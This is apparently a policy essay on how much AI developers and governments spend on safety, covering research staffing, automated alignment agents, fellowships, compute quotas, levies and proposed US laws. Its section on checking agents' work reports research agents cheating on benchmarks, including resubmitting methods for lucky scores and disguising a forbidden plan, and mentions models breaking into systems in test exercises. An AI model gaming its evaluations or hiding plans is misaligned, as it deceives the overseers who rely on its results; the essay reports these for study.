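Developers may underspend on safety by less than the simplest race models predict. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that buy access to an AI system and bear costs when it is unsafe. These businesses will pay more for a safer system, which gives its developer a reason to invest in safety, and competition among the businesses generally increases that investment. This incentive is probably strongest for failures that customers can see and price, such as a coding agent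 deleting their files. It is weaker for a loss of control over AI, because most of the people harmed would not be the developer's customers.

Developers might also slow down together if they all think the danger is high enough. Gan summarises a model of two firms by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, in which the race can go on forever only if the risk of disaster is low. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Anthropic's six-week delay of its next model did not depend on rivals promising the same, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than the years of delay under Gan's common rule.

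### How much society should spend

Gan takes the limit on lost services as given, so his model can't show how large the loss should be. Jones (2025) addresses that question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, using the value that governments put on lives.

US policymakers value a life at around $10 million. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, which is more than yearly US economic output (GDP) per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, Jones calculates that spending about 5 percent of GDP each year could be justified, depending on how much it reduces the risk. In most scenarios in his full model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. By comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19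 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

One percent of a $30 trillion economy, about the size of the American one, is $300 billion a year. Anthropic's estimate of its safety share implies that it spent roughly $360 million on compute for safety research in the first half of 2026. Jones's amount is far larger, though it would cover everything that society does about the risk.

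His method also shows why a company's interest in safety is so much smaller than society's. If protecting one person from a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000, protecting Anthropic's 5,000 or so employees is worth around $500 million, and protecting 340 million Americans is worth $34 trillion. The company's shareholders have a stake too, but most of the benefit of its safety research goes to people who don't pay for it.

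The largest uncertainty in Jones's calculation is how much risk the money would remove. The $100,000 is the value of eliminating a 1 percent risk completely. If a programme removed only a tenth of that risk, it would be worth about 0.5 percent of GDP a year, so spending 5 percent on it would cost about ten times what it was worth. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about his work for Stanford's business school, that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

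## Whether extra money and staff can be put to use

Jones's spending estimates and Gan's compute schedules both assume that safety researchers could use the extra resources. Gan's best schedule immediately raises safety research from 5 percent of a developer's compute to more than a third, about a sevenfold increase. Whether a real team could run seven times as many useful experiments depends on its absorptive capacity, which is how much extra money, compute or staff it can take on before further additions achieve little.

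The number of safety researchers grows much more slowly than a budget can. By rough counts, technical AI safety organisations had about 600 people in 2025, twice as many as in 2022. A developer that doubles its safety team in six months is trying to do what took those organisations three years. But the counts miss many people who do safety work at universities and companies, and research output has grown faster than headcount. By an automated count of titles and abstracts, three leading machine learning conferences accepted 744 AI safety papers in 2025, up from 370 a year earlier. Most of that growth came from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations, so people already trained in machine learning can evidently start publishing on safety fairly quickly.

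### The shortage of supervisors

MATS, a non-profit that trains AI safety researchers in Berkeley and London, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They described a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality drops, even if there is money to hire more.

A senior researcher who gives each of four juniors three hours a week spends 12 hours supervising. If her team's budget doubles and she gets eight juniors, she spends 24 hours and has little time for her own research. If she keeps to 12 hours, each junior gets half as much help, and more of them will spend months on experiments that an experienced colleague would have stopped in the first week.

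Many organisations hire only people who need very little supervision, and prefer candidates they or a trusted colleague have worked with. When budgets rise everywhere at once, these organisations compete for the same few people. A developer that hires a senior researcher away from a non-profit enlarges its own team without adding anyone to the field.

The interviews recorded impressions rather than measurements, and MATS, which runs a training programme, has an interest in the conclusion. But its admissions figures fit the account. According to MATS, the summer 2026 fellowship had 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and fellows could expect at least an hour a week with a mentor. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, an internal MATS analysis, counts 2,210 completed applications for those places, up from 1,296 for the previous group. About 600 applicants reached the final stage, or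 five for every place. With more mentors, some of the rejected finalists could probably have done useful work.

### Research questions and access

More money helps most when researchers already know which experiments to run. A team with ten experiments ready, each needing 100 chips, can use 1,000 chips immediately, but another 1,000 would sit idle until someone designs more experiments.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success. One fairly crisp task is making a model give in less often to users who are wrong, without hurting its maths. A fuzzy one is working out whether a model's good behaviour in tests means it will behave well when it runs a laboratory. Ten new researchers could start on the first task at once, but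 they might spend a year on the second without agreeing on what would count as evidence.

Outside researchers also need access to the right models. An early checkpoint, or saved version, of a commercial model shows what the model was like before most of its alignment training, but developers rarely let outsiders study one. MATS's interviewees said that people outside the frontier companies had no way to study how safety methods work in production systems. Stronger security may reduce access further. Mathur reports that Anthropic plans to move more of its research to restricted clusters. It has to limit who can use them, which may exclude some safety researchers.

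Some evaluations also require a government security clearance. Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon may involve classified information, and a developer cannot pay to have a researcher's background check finished quickly.

### Engineers from capability teams

The engineers Anthropic moved in 2026 already had access to its models and knew its systems. MATS distinguishes safety research at frontier companies from implementation, which turns research ideas into working production systems. An implementation engineer might have to make a model refuse more dangerous requests without making it worse at coding or following instructions. These jobs require senior software skills, and companies mostly fill them from their own engineering staff.

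Reinforcement learning engineers could start by writing tests for misaligned behaviour. In its assessment of its models' cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says that its audits before release had not revealed how serious the misalignment was. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that can't be solved within the systems the model is allowed to attack. The model passes if it stops and reports the problem, and fails if it breaks into something else. An engineer who already builds training tasks could write another such exercise in the first week. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had become less common across its production models, and hypothesises that updated training environments are the reason. If so, this kind of engineering has already made the models safer.

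Inference engineers can build monitoring that keeps up with thousands of sessions, and pre-training engineers can remove hazardous documents from the training data. Both tasks are clear, and somebody can check the results.

Becoming a safety researcher probably takes longer than Anthropic's six-week delay. The main MATS fellowship lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and the organisations MATS interviewed said three months was often too short to tell whether someone could work independently or only under close supervision. An experienced engineer will learn faster than most fellows. But interviewees found research taste, the ability to see which questions are worth pursuing, the hardest skill to teach, and a good record in pre-training doesn't guarantee good judgement about alignment.

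### Spending on compute instead of salaries

If supervisors are scarce, a developer could spend the money on AI agents that do the research. Anthropic has run two experiments of this kind. In the first, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Claude looked for ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one.

The second experiment is closer to everyday safety work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten faults in small open models. The faults were sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and concealing uncertainty.

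Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks and shared it with the other agents. For each benchmark, the program measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one the method had closed. The score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

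The agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

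Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted an idea once and never saw how it scored, while the agents could revise theirs all day. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts with noisy scores, so it is partly luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the model and passed the check on its other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. The human participants also may not have been the strongest researchers in the field.

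Anthropic's summary gives a more striking figure for deception, where automated researchers closed 85 percent of the gap and humans closed 20 percent. The 85 percent averages the best results of several runs, and the 20 percent averages six people's single attempts. The automated researchers' lead shrinks to 20 percent when Anthropic compares their best method with the best human proposal.

Agents cost much less than human researchers, though the difference in quality is uncertain. An agent cost about $4 an hour in inference, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. The $960 excludes the cost of the chips used for training and the people who built and checked the benchmarks.

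A safety team that suddenly gets more compute could start work like this within days, without hiring anyone. It might not need its senior staff to suggest ideas either. In 30 further runs, Chen and colleagues gave agents a human idea to start from, and those agents did no better than agents that chose their own direction. But all the agents had read the published literature, so the result doesn't show that they could do without human research.

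This work can absorb only a limited amount of money. Anthropic's estimate implies roughly $360 million for safety research compute in half a year, which would pay for the inference of about 20,000 such agents running day and night, but nobody has enough good benchmarks to keep them busy. Harder problems would use more compute per experiment, since some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, but agents would then get far fewer attempts.

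Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to production, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early checkpoint of the stronger Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The test covered only the ten faults, and nobody checked whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

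### Who checks the agents' work

Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI argue that automated alignment research could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so when human judgement is unreliable, the mistakes that remain will mostly be those reviewers don't notice.

Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. One might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested for hidden plans. Agents built on the same model are also likely to miss the same problems. If ten studies each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a model is safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If a single shared assumption causes all the errors, the chance is still 10 percent.

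The objection applies least to the work in Anthropic's study, which used benchmarks to judge whether a method succeeded. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. Even with clear scores, 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 percent) involved cheating. In most cases, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Some agents imitated a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Anthropic found the cheating by having Opus 4.8, the same model the agents were built on, read their work and reasoning. The company warns that this check may not work on future models.

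Checking takes time from people who are already scarce. Spending an hour on each of the 1,601 methods would take one person 40 working weeks. MATS's interviewees described the same problem in ordinary programming, where senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed but juniors often accept it. Adding agents may also make the work harder to trust, as Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. A developer that buys agents instead of hiring researchers will still need people who can recognise a bad result.

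### Paying outside researchers

Developers can also fund people outside the company. Anthropic started its fellowship as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, and says it now gives each fellow a stipend, a mentor and about $15,000 a month for compute. Chen did the study as an Anthropic fellow. At $4 an hour each, five of Chen's agents could run all month on the current compute budget for one fellow.

Counting the whole fellowship programme as safety spending would overstate how much goes to safety, because by September 2026 it also had tracks in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine learning systems (USC Viterbi, 2026).

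OpenAI's first Safety Fellowship runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. OpenAI offers a monthly stipend, compute and mentoring, and expects a substantial result by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*, fellows receive API credits but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. They can therefore test models the company already sells, but can't check its claims about unreleased ones. The deadline favours projects that fit into five months.

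The company that funds this research has a stake in the results. More than 35 percent of past Anthropic fellows went on to work there full time, and a fellow who hopes for a job has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company, even if nobody asks for favourable results. This doesn't make the research worthless. Chen's paper, for example, reports in detail how Claude cheated. But a developer is unlikely to pay outsiders to investigate whether it should stop training its next model.

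The timing of OpenAI's fellowship announcement also raised questions about motive. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), the announcement came hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved safety teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in tax filings. OpenAI must have planned the programme before that day, but it could have chosen when to announce it.

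An intermediary can reduce a developer's influence over researchers. MATS gives its autumn 2026 fellows $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for compute, and its donors include philanthropic funders such as Coefficient Giving. But many of its mentors work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the developers still influence what fellows study.

### Is money the bottleneck?

Many people who lead AI safety organisations think talent, not money, now limits the field. If they are right, doubling a safety budget within months will mostly raise salaries and pay for hasty projects. A developer might do more good by moving a few excellent people to safety work than by giving its safety teams another $100 million.

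The sceptics are right about supervisors, but their argument applies less well to compute and engineering. OpenAI's Superalignment team had researchers with ideas but could not get the chips to test them. Some of the larger organisations in MATS's interviews clearly had room to grow, but internal headcount limits kept them from hiring. Security and monitoring can also use experienced engineers straight away.

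Supervisors are scarce partly because nobody paid to train enough of them several years ago. A team with ten senior researchers who can each supervise four people has room for 40 juniors. If its funding lasts four years and ten of those juniors become supervisors, it has room for 80. Few of them will have learned enough to supervise anyone if the money stops after a year. MATS says that 75 percent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, so people who enter the field often stay when there are jobs for them.

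Automation may discourage managers from training junior staff. Organisations told MATS that they expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years. A manager with a one-year budget will probably buy AI agents instead of hiring juniors, and then have nobody to promote when senior staff leave. Training juniors makes sense only if the manager expects funding to last into the third and fourth years, which neither a five-month fellowship nor a staff transfer with no stated duration assures.

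## Rules and outside pressure that change developers' budgets

A fellowship or a staff transfer lasts only as long as a company's executives want to pay for it. A law could bind both those executives and their successors. Lawmakers can set a quota for how much of a developer's compute or money goes to safety. Or they can set a condition, such as passing an outside test before release, and let the developer work out how much it must spend to meet it. The laws now in force set only conditions, and most of these are mild.

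### Minimum shares

The best-known quota, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for in 2024, would reserve at least a third of AI research and development budgets for safety and ethical use. A third of Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 would be about $2 billion, more than five times its estimated spending on compute for safety research. To check such a quota, an auditor would need research accounts that developers mostly don't keep, and would have to decide what counts as ethical use.

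The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes more exact terms, which the group calls tentative. They would apply once AI can fully automate software engineering, which members of the group expect between 2027 and 2030. Each frontier developer would then have to use at least, say, 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Anthropic's compute use in the first half of 2026 provides a rough baseline for judging the change, if free users count as customers.

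| Use of compute | First half of 2026 (estimate) | Under the proposed minimums |
|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | 34% ($3.0 billion) | 70% ($6.3 billion) |
| Safety research | 4% ($0.4 billion) | 25% ($2.2 billion) |
| Everything else, including capability research | 62% ($5.6 billion) | 5% ($0.4 billion) |

Both proposals would give safety research roughly $2 billion, but Bengio's would leave about $4 billion for capability research and internal use, while the AI Futures Project's would leave about $400 million. Anthropic would also have twice as much compute to sell, so it might earn more in the short run while its next models fell behind schedule.

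Third-party or government auditors, with access like that of privileged employees, would check that compute reported as serving customers is used for that. The proposal bars developers from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, because a developer could otherwise have an outside firm generate training data on its models and then buy the data back. The group thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be sufficient if penalties were harsh enough.

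In California, State Senator Josh Becker has announced a Frontier AI Safety Act that would make major developers dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report the investment publicly and submit to independent verification. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) does not specify the percentage, and according to its headline, the bill had not yet been introduced.

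A quota could also take effect at a set level of capability. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the blogger ptd (2026) proposes devoting a quarter of compute to safety once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. ptd bases the 25 percent on nuclear power, estimating that safety makes up 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs. The comparison is loose, because a reactor's containment building is only for safety, while the same chips can be used for safety or capabilities research. ptd concedes that 205 is late, because AI would outperform top human experts at about 210, according to the AI Futures Project's model.

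### Gaming a quota

Developers could easily meet a safety-compute quota by relabeling existing work, and the AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could reliably tell safety research from capability research. It proposes making developers publish whatever they do with the safety compute. If a company spent $100 million of that compute on a better training method, it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would get the method free. The auditor would then only have to check that the company published the work.

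Researchers who must publish all their code will avoid using production code, so their experiments may reveal little about the models the company sells. The group would allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask the auditors for others. It would start the minimum at about 5 percent of compute, low enough that it would do little harm if all of it went to capability research, and raise it only if the rule was working. A developer could also donate the compute to safety non-profits.

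Genuine safety research can also advance capability. The group assumes that the 25 percent of compute used for safety research would speed up capability as much as another 5 percent of compute for capability research would. Gan also uses this ratio of one fifth. Capability research would then have the equivalent of 10 percent of compute. By Gan's formula, a developer that started with 50 percent of its compute on capability research would advance at about 45 percent of its old pace, with the same model and the same number of chips. A regulator could therefore tolerate considerable overlap between safety and capability research and still slow the developer down.

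The publication rule doesn't prevent waste. A company could fill its quota with cheap, uninformative experiments and publish them all, especially if it had too few senior researchers to design better ones. The AI Futures Project admits that a constant quota provides most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The time would be more valuable later.

### Levies and tax credits

A levy would take money from developers and let someone else spend it on safety research. Gan notes that Jones's paper on how much society should spend ends with the question of whether a tax on GPUs, the chips used for AI, should fund such research. A 5 percent tax on Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 would have raised about $450 million, more than the company's estimated spending on compute for safety research.

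To collect a levy on compute, the tax authority would only need to know what a developer paid for it, which auditors can already verify. But the levy would make safety experiments more expensive along with other uses of compute, and if they were exempt, someone would have to decide which experiments qualify. Much of the revenue would presumably go to outside researchers, who often can't get access to the models they need to study. Lawmakers might instead use a tax to discourage risky development. Gan cites Guerreiro and colleagues, who find that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk.

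A tax credit would leave the money with the developer. Suppose the government pays back 20 percent of spending on safety research. A company that starts a $50 million research programme would get $10 million, but a company that relabels $90 million of existing work on making models follow instructions as safety research would get $18 million without changing what it does. Paying only for increases over the previous year would exclude spending already labelled as safety research, but a company could still collect the credit by relabelling other existing work. A credit therefore probably needs stricter auditing than a levy.

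### Disclosure laws in force

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their plans for managing severe risks, report on new models and notify the state of critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes all three as transparency legislation, which Anthropic supported.

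Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful new general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start fining developers that don't comply.

None of these laws sets a minimum for safety spending, and a developer may be able to comply with a disclosure law mostly through the work of writers and lawyers. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi takes this as proof that the company will make one submission for the law and another "for real". In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If he is right, the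 law gave Anthropic no new reason to spend on monitoring its internal agents.

### From an audit duty to the budget

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), these developers would have to hire licensed independent auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. The auditors would check whether the developer was following its own published safety plan.

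To prepare for the audit, the developer needs records of which tests it ran and who approved each exception. It also has to run every test in the plan, answer the auditors' questions and fix what they find. The amounts below are invented, but they show where the costs would appear.

| Yearly effect of the audit duty | Cost ($ million) | Where it appears in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Two audits by an outside firm | 6 | Professional fees |
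| Ten people who keep records and answer auditors | 5 | Staff |
| Tests promised in the safety plan | 10 | Mostly compute |
| Thirty engineers who fix what the auditors find | 15 | Staff |
| One release delayed by two weeks | 200 | Lost revenue |

The developer spends $36 million, including $25 million on tests and repairs. The other $11 million goes toward making its claims checkable, which is useful but doesn't by itself make a model safer. No safety budget includes the delay, but it costs far more than everything else, so the company has a strong reason to hire more testers if they can shorten the wait.

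The draft has two weaknesses as a way to increase spending. Auditors would judge a developer against its own plan, so a company could do much less testing if it promised to "test appropriately" than if it promised 50 difficult tests. The fines, up to $1 million per violation per day, are also small compared with a large developer's revenue, which for Anthropic averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. A company that could earn an extra $100 million a week by releasing a model early would pay at most $7 million a week for one violation.

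Developers would find a power to stop a release much harder to ignore. Obernolte and Trahan later split their draft into several bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

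### Safety cases and a limit on risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The AI Futures Project would eventually like to replace compute quotas with a system based on safety cases. Several outside organisations would examine each developer and estimate the chance that its work over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and set a maximum risk, for example 1 percent a month.

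If the assessors put a developer at 1.5 percent, it could withdraw a risky model from internal use, pay for better monitoring, or switch to a safer but less efficient way of building AI, and it would presumably choose the cheapest option. Under a compute quota, by contrast, a developer would get no credit for using an algorithm that was safer but needed ten times as many chips.

The AI Futures Project's 1 percent limit comes from a worked example in which this system cuts the total risk of an AI takeover to around 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. Spread over three companies, that risk averages roughly 1 percent a month for each. This is very high by the standards of other industries. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, allows a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The group warns that even the 1 percent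 limit might be extremely hard to meet, because AI would be changing so fast.

Nobody has yet shown that assessors can make such estimates reliably. The group notes that METR's existing reports on developers contain no numerical estimates of risk, and expects companies to press assessors for low ones. A monthly limit also gives developers little reason to fund alignment research that takes years to produce results. And a hostile government could use the assessors' judgements to punish a company it dislikes, which would be harder with a uniform compute quota.

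### Amodei's legislative proposal

Amodei's essay of November 30, 2026 relies mainly on conditions. He calls it "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five principles:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before they start training it or using it internally, as well as before they release it, and disclose serious incidents.
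- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and audit developers. Authorities could block a model's release, and also its training or internal use, if it posed an unacceptable risk.
- Embedded evaluators would check how safety measures work in practice.
- A much more capable model could not help improve its successors for 60 to 90 days, and regulators could extend the wait.
- Authorities could stop the training or use of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

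Under these rules, developers would need safety staff earlier. If a developer has to assess a model before training, its testers and security engineers must be ready months before the model can be sold. During the waiting period, the most valuable research use of a new model would be safety work, assuming the law exempts that work as Anthropic's own 14-day trial does. The last principle would tie capability research to safety. If a company could not start a billion-dollar training run until its security improved, it would have a strong reason to move engineers to security.

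Amodei's November proposal goes further than his *Policy on the AI Exponential* from June by covering training and internal use as well as deployment. The June proposal compared AI models to aircraft and asked for an authority like the FAA. It would have let the government block a model's deployment after tests of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.

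A draft bill that Anthropic privately gave to members of Congress is much weaker. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The draft would also override some state laws, whereas Amodei's essay asks for a federal minimum that states can exceed in most areas. thezvi judged the draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing", given the state law it would replace.

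None of these proposals is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) reports that senators were discussing a duty of care, which would require developers to prove they take reasonable precautions and allow the government to send in its own auditors.

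President Donald Trump has suggested he would not sign new rules for AI. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to join them. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster.

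### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check its controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, treats the one-page document as corporate self-policing.

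On paper, the accord would create many of the same costs as an audit law. A company with no team checking its controls would have to pay for one, which could matter at xAI, where the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team in July. But a company could also assign the job to two existing employees. The accord appoints no common auditor, specifies no testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It changed less for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised to admit embedded evaluators. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

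Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that a single company going back on its voluntary commitments could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The companies cannot easily strengthen the accord themselves, because an agreement among competitors to sell less or research more slowly could look like a cartel. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination between developers are legally challenging and need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

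### Employees, customers, insurers and investors

Developers' own employees may have more influence than the accord, because they are hard to replace. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a policy research group. But they asked for government action, and their signatures don't oblige their employers to reallocate any computing power.

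Recruits can put pressure on a budget more directly. Amodei says he asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice afterward. He is describing his own company's strategy, and thezvi suspects that some candidates mention a practice mainly to show that they will fit in at Anthropic. Competitors may also copy what recruits can easily see, such as a published policy, and neglect less visible work such as monitoring.

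Amodei says customers sometimes have a similar effect. A bank that buys a coding agent can demand proof that it won't delete files, and can buy from a competitor instead. Insurers could charge less to developers that pass an outside audit. But a premium would reflect only losses the insurer might have to pay, and the damage from a permanent loss of control over AI could exceed the insurance industry's total assets. Legal liability has the same limit. Amodei wants to keep liability alongside regulation, so that a company that obeys the rules can still be liable for harm it carelessly causes.

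Investor pressure has worked both for and against slowing AI development. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its delay, but AI-related shares fell worldwide in September after industry leaders called for slower development, according to Reuters. Shareholders may accept a short delay at one company more easily than slower growth across the industry.

### Small firms and captured regulators

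Audits take a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. The $36 million in the example would be about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its pace in the first half of 2026, but 7 percent for a company that earns $500 million. Thresholds protect start-ups from this. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's June framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its AI research costs over $1 billion a year. A company just above the threshold would still be at a disadvantage, and one just below it might delay growing. Lower fees for smaller companies would help, but their dangerous models would need the same tests as those of larger companies.

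Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, has a broader objection to Amodei's plan. In remarks relayed by Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that requirements affordable only to companies with large legal teams would let established developers write the rules and shut others out. He also says Amodei doesn't address how to keep the officials with power over AI honest. This second criticism is unfair, because Amodei asks for protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions in his June essay, though he doesn't explain how they would work.

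Anthropic's draft bill gives the capture objection some support. The draft would let developers pay their auditors directly as long as the pay didn't depend on the results, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. An auditor who hopes to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. The draft also makes it very hard for the government to stop a model. It looks more like an attempt to make regulation tolerable for a large developer than a plan to crush small competitors, though both can result from regulatory capture.

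Trump has made almost the opposite argument, asking when industry leaders had ever sought regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Rules that Anthropic supports could still be good rules. It would be safer for the government to choose the auditors and pay them from a levy, so that no developer could fire a strict one. Government auditors also need enough staff and money. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a related criticism of an OpenAI framework, which lists obligations without stating the prerequisites they depend on.

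### Rivals abroad

Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the risk that China will catch up. A quota that cut American capability research to 5 percent of compute would help competitors that kept theirs at 50 percent.

Amodei replies that the United States should slow China down as well, by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access from China to data centres, and acting against distillation, in which one company trains its model on the output of another's. He estimates that Chinese models are 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones, and thinks this gap leaves room for reasonable precautions.

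The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers lead China's by 4 to 8 months. But it thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using American methods. It also argues that racing ahead with poor security could give China the results. On that view, the security part of safety work can protect the lead that allows for the rest. The one-year estimate is uncertain and would shrink if Chinese developers got better at finding their own methods.

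Export controls could make it harder to get China to adopt similar rules. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If China won't cooperate, the AI Futures Project would let the United States relax its limit on risk whenever Chinese development sped up. American developers would then have less reason to keep paying for some of their safety work, but they wouldn't know this until after China had sped up.

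## How US agencies can move money to AI testing

Most of the stricter rules proposed by lawmakers and developers would give government testers more work. In the United States, that work would fall mainly to CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Budget documents still use its earlier name, CAISI. The centre received $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, and the same amount in each of the previous two years. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to make the centre permanent, thinks it will need closer to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The $90 million difference is about what Anthropic took in on an average day in the first half of 2026.

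Anthropic's executives could move that much money between teams with a single decision, but the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, could not do the same even if he fully agreed with Obernolte. The centre can legally receive money from other federal budgets in several ways, but most are limited, and the broader ones require a new law.

### Permission and money

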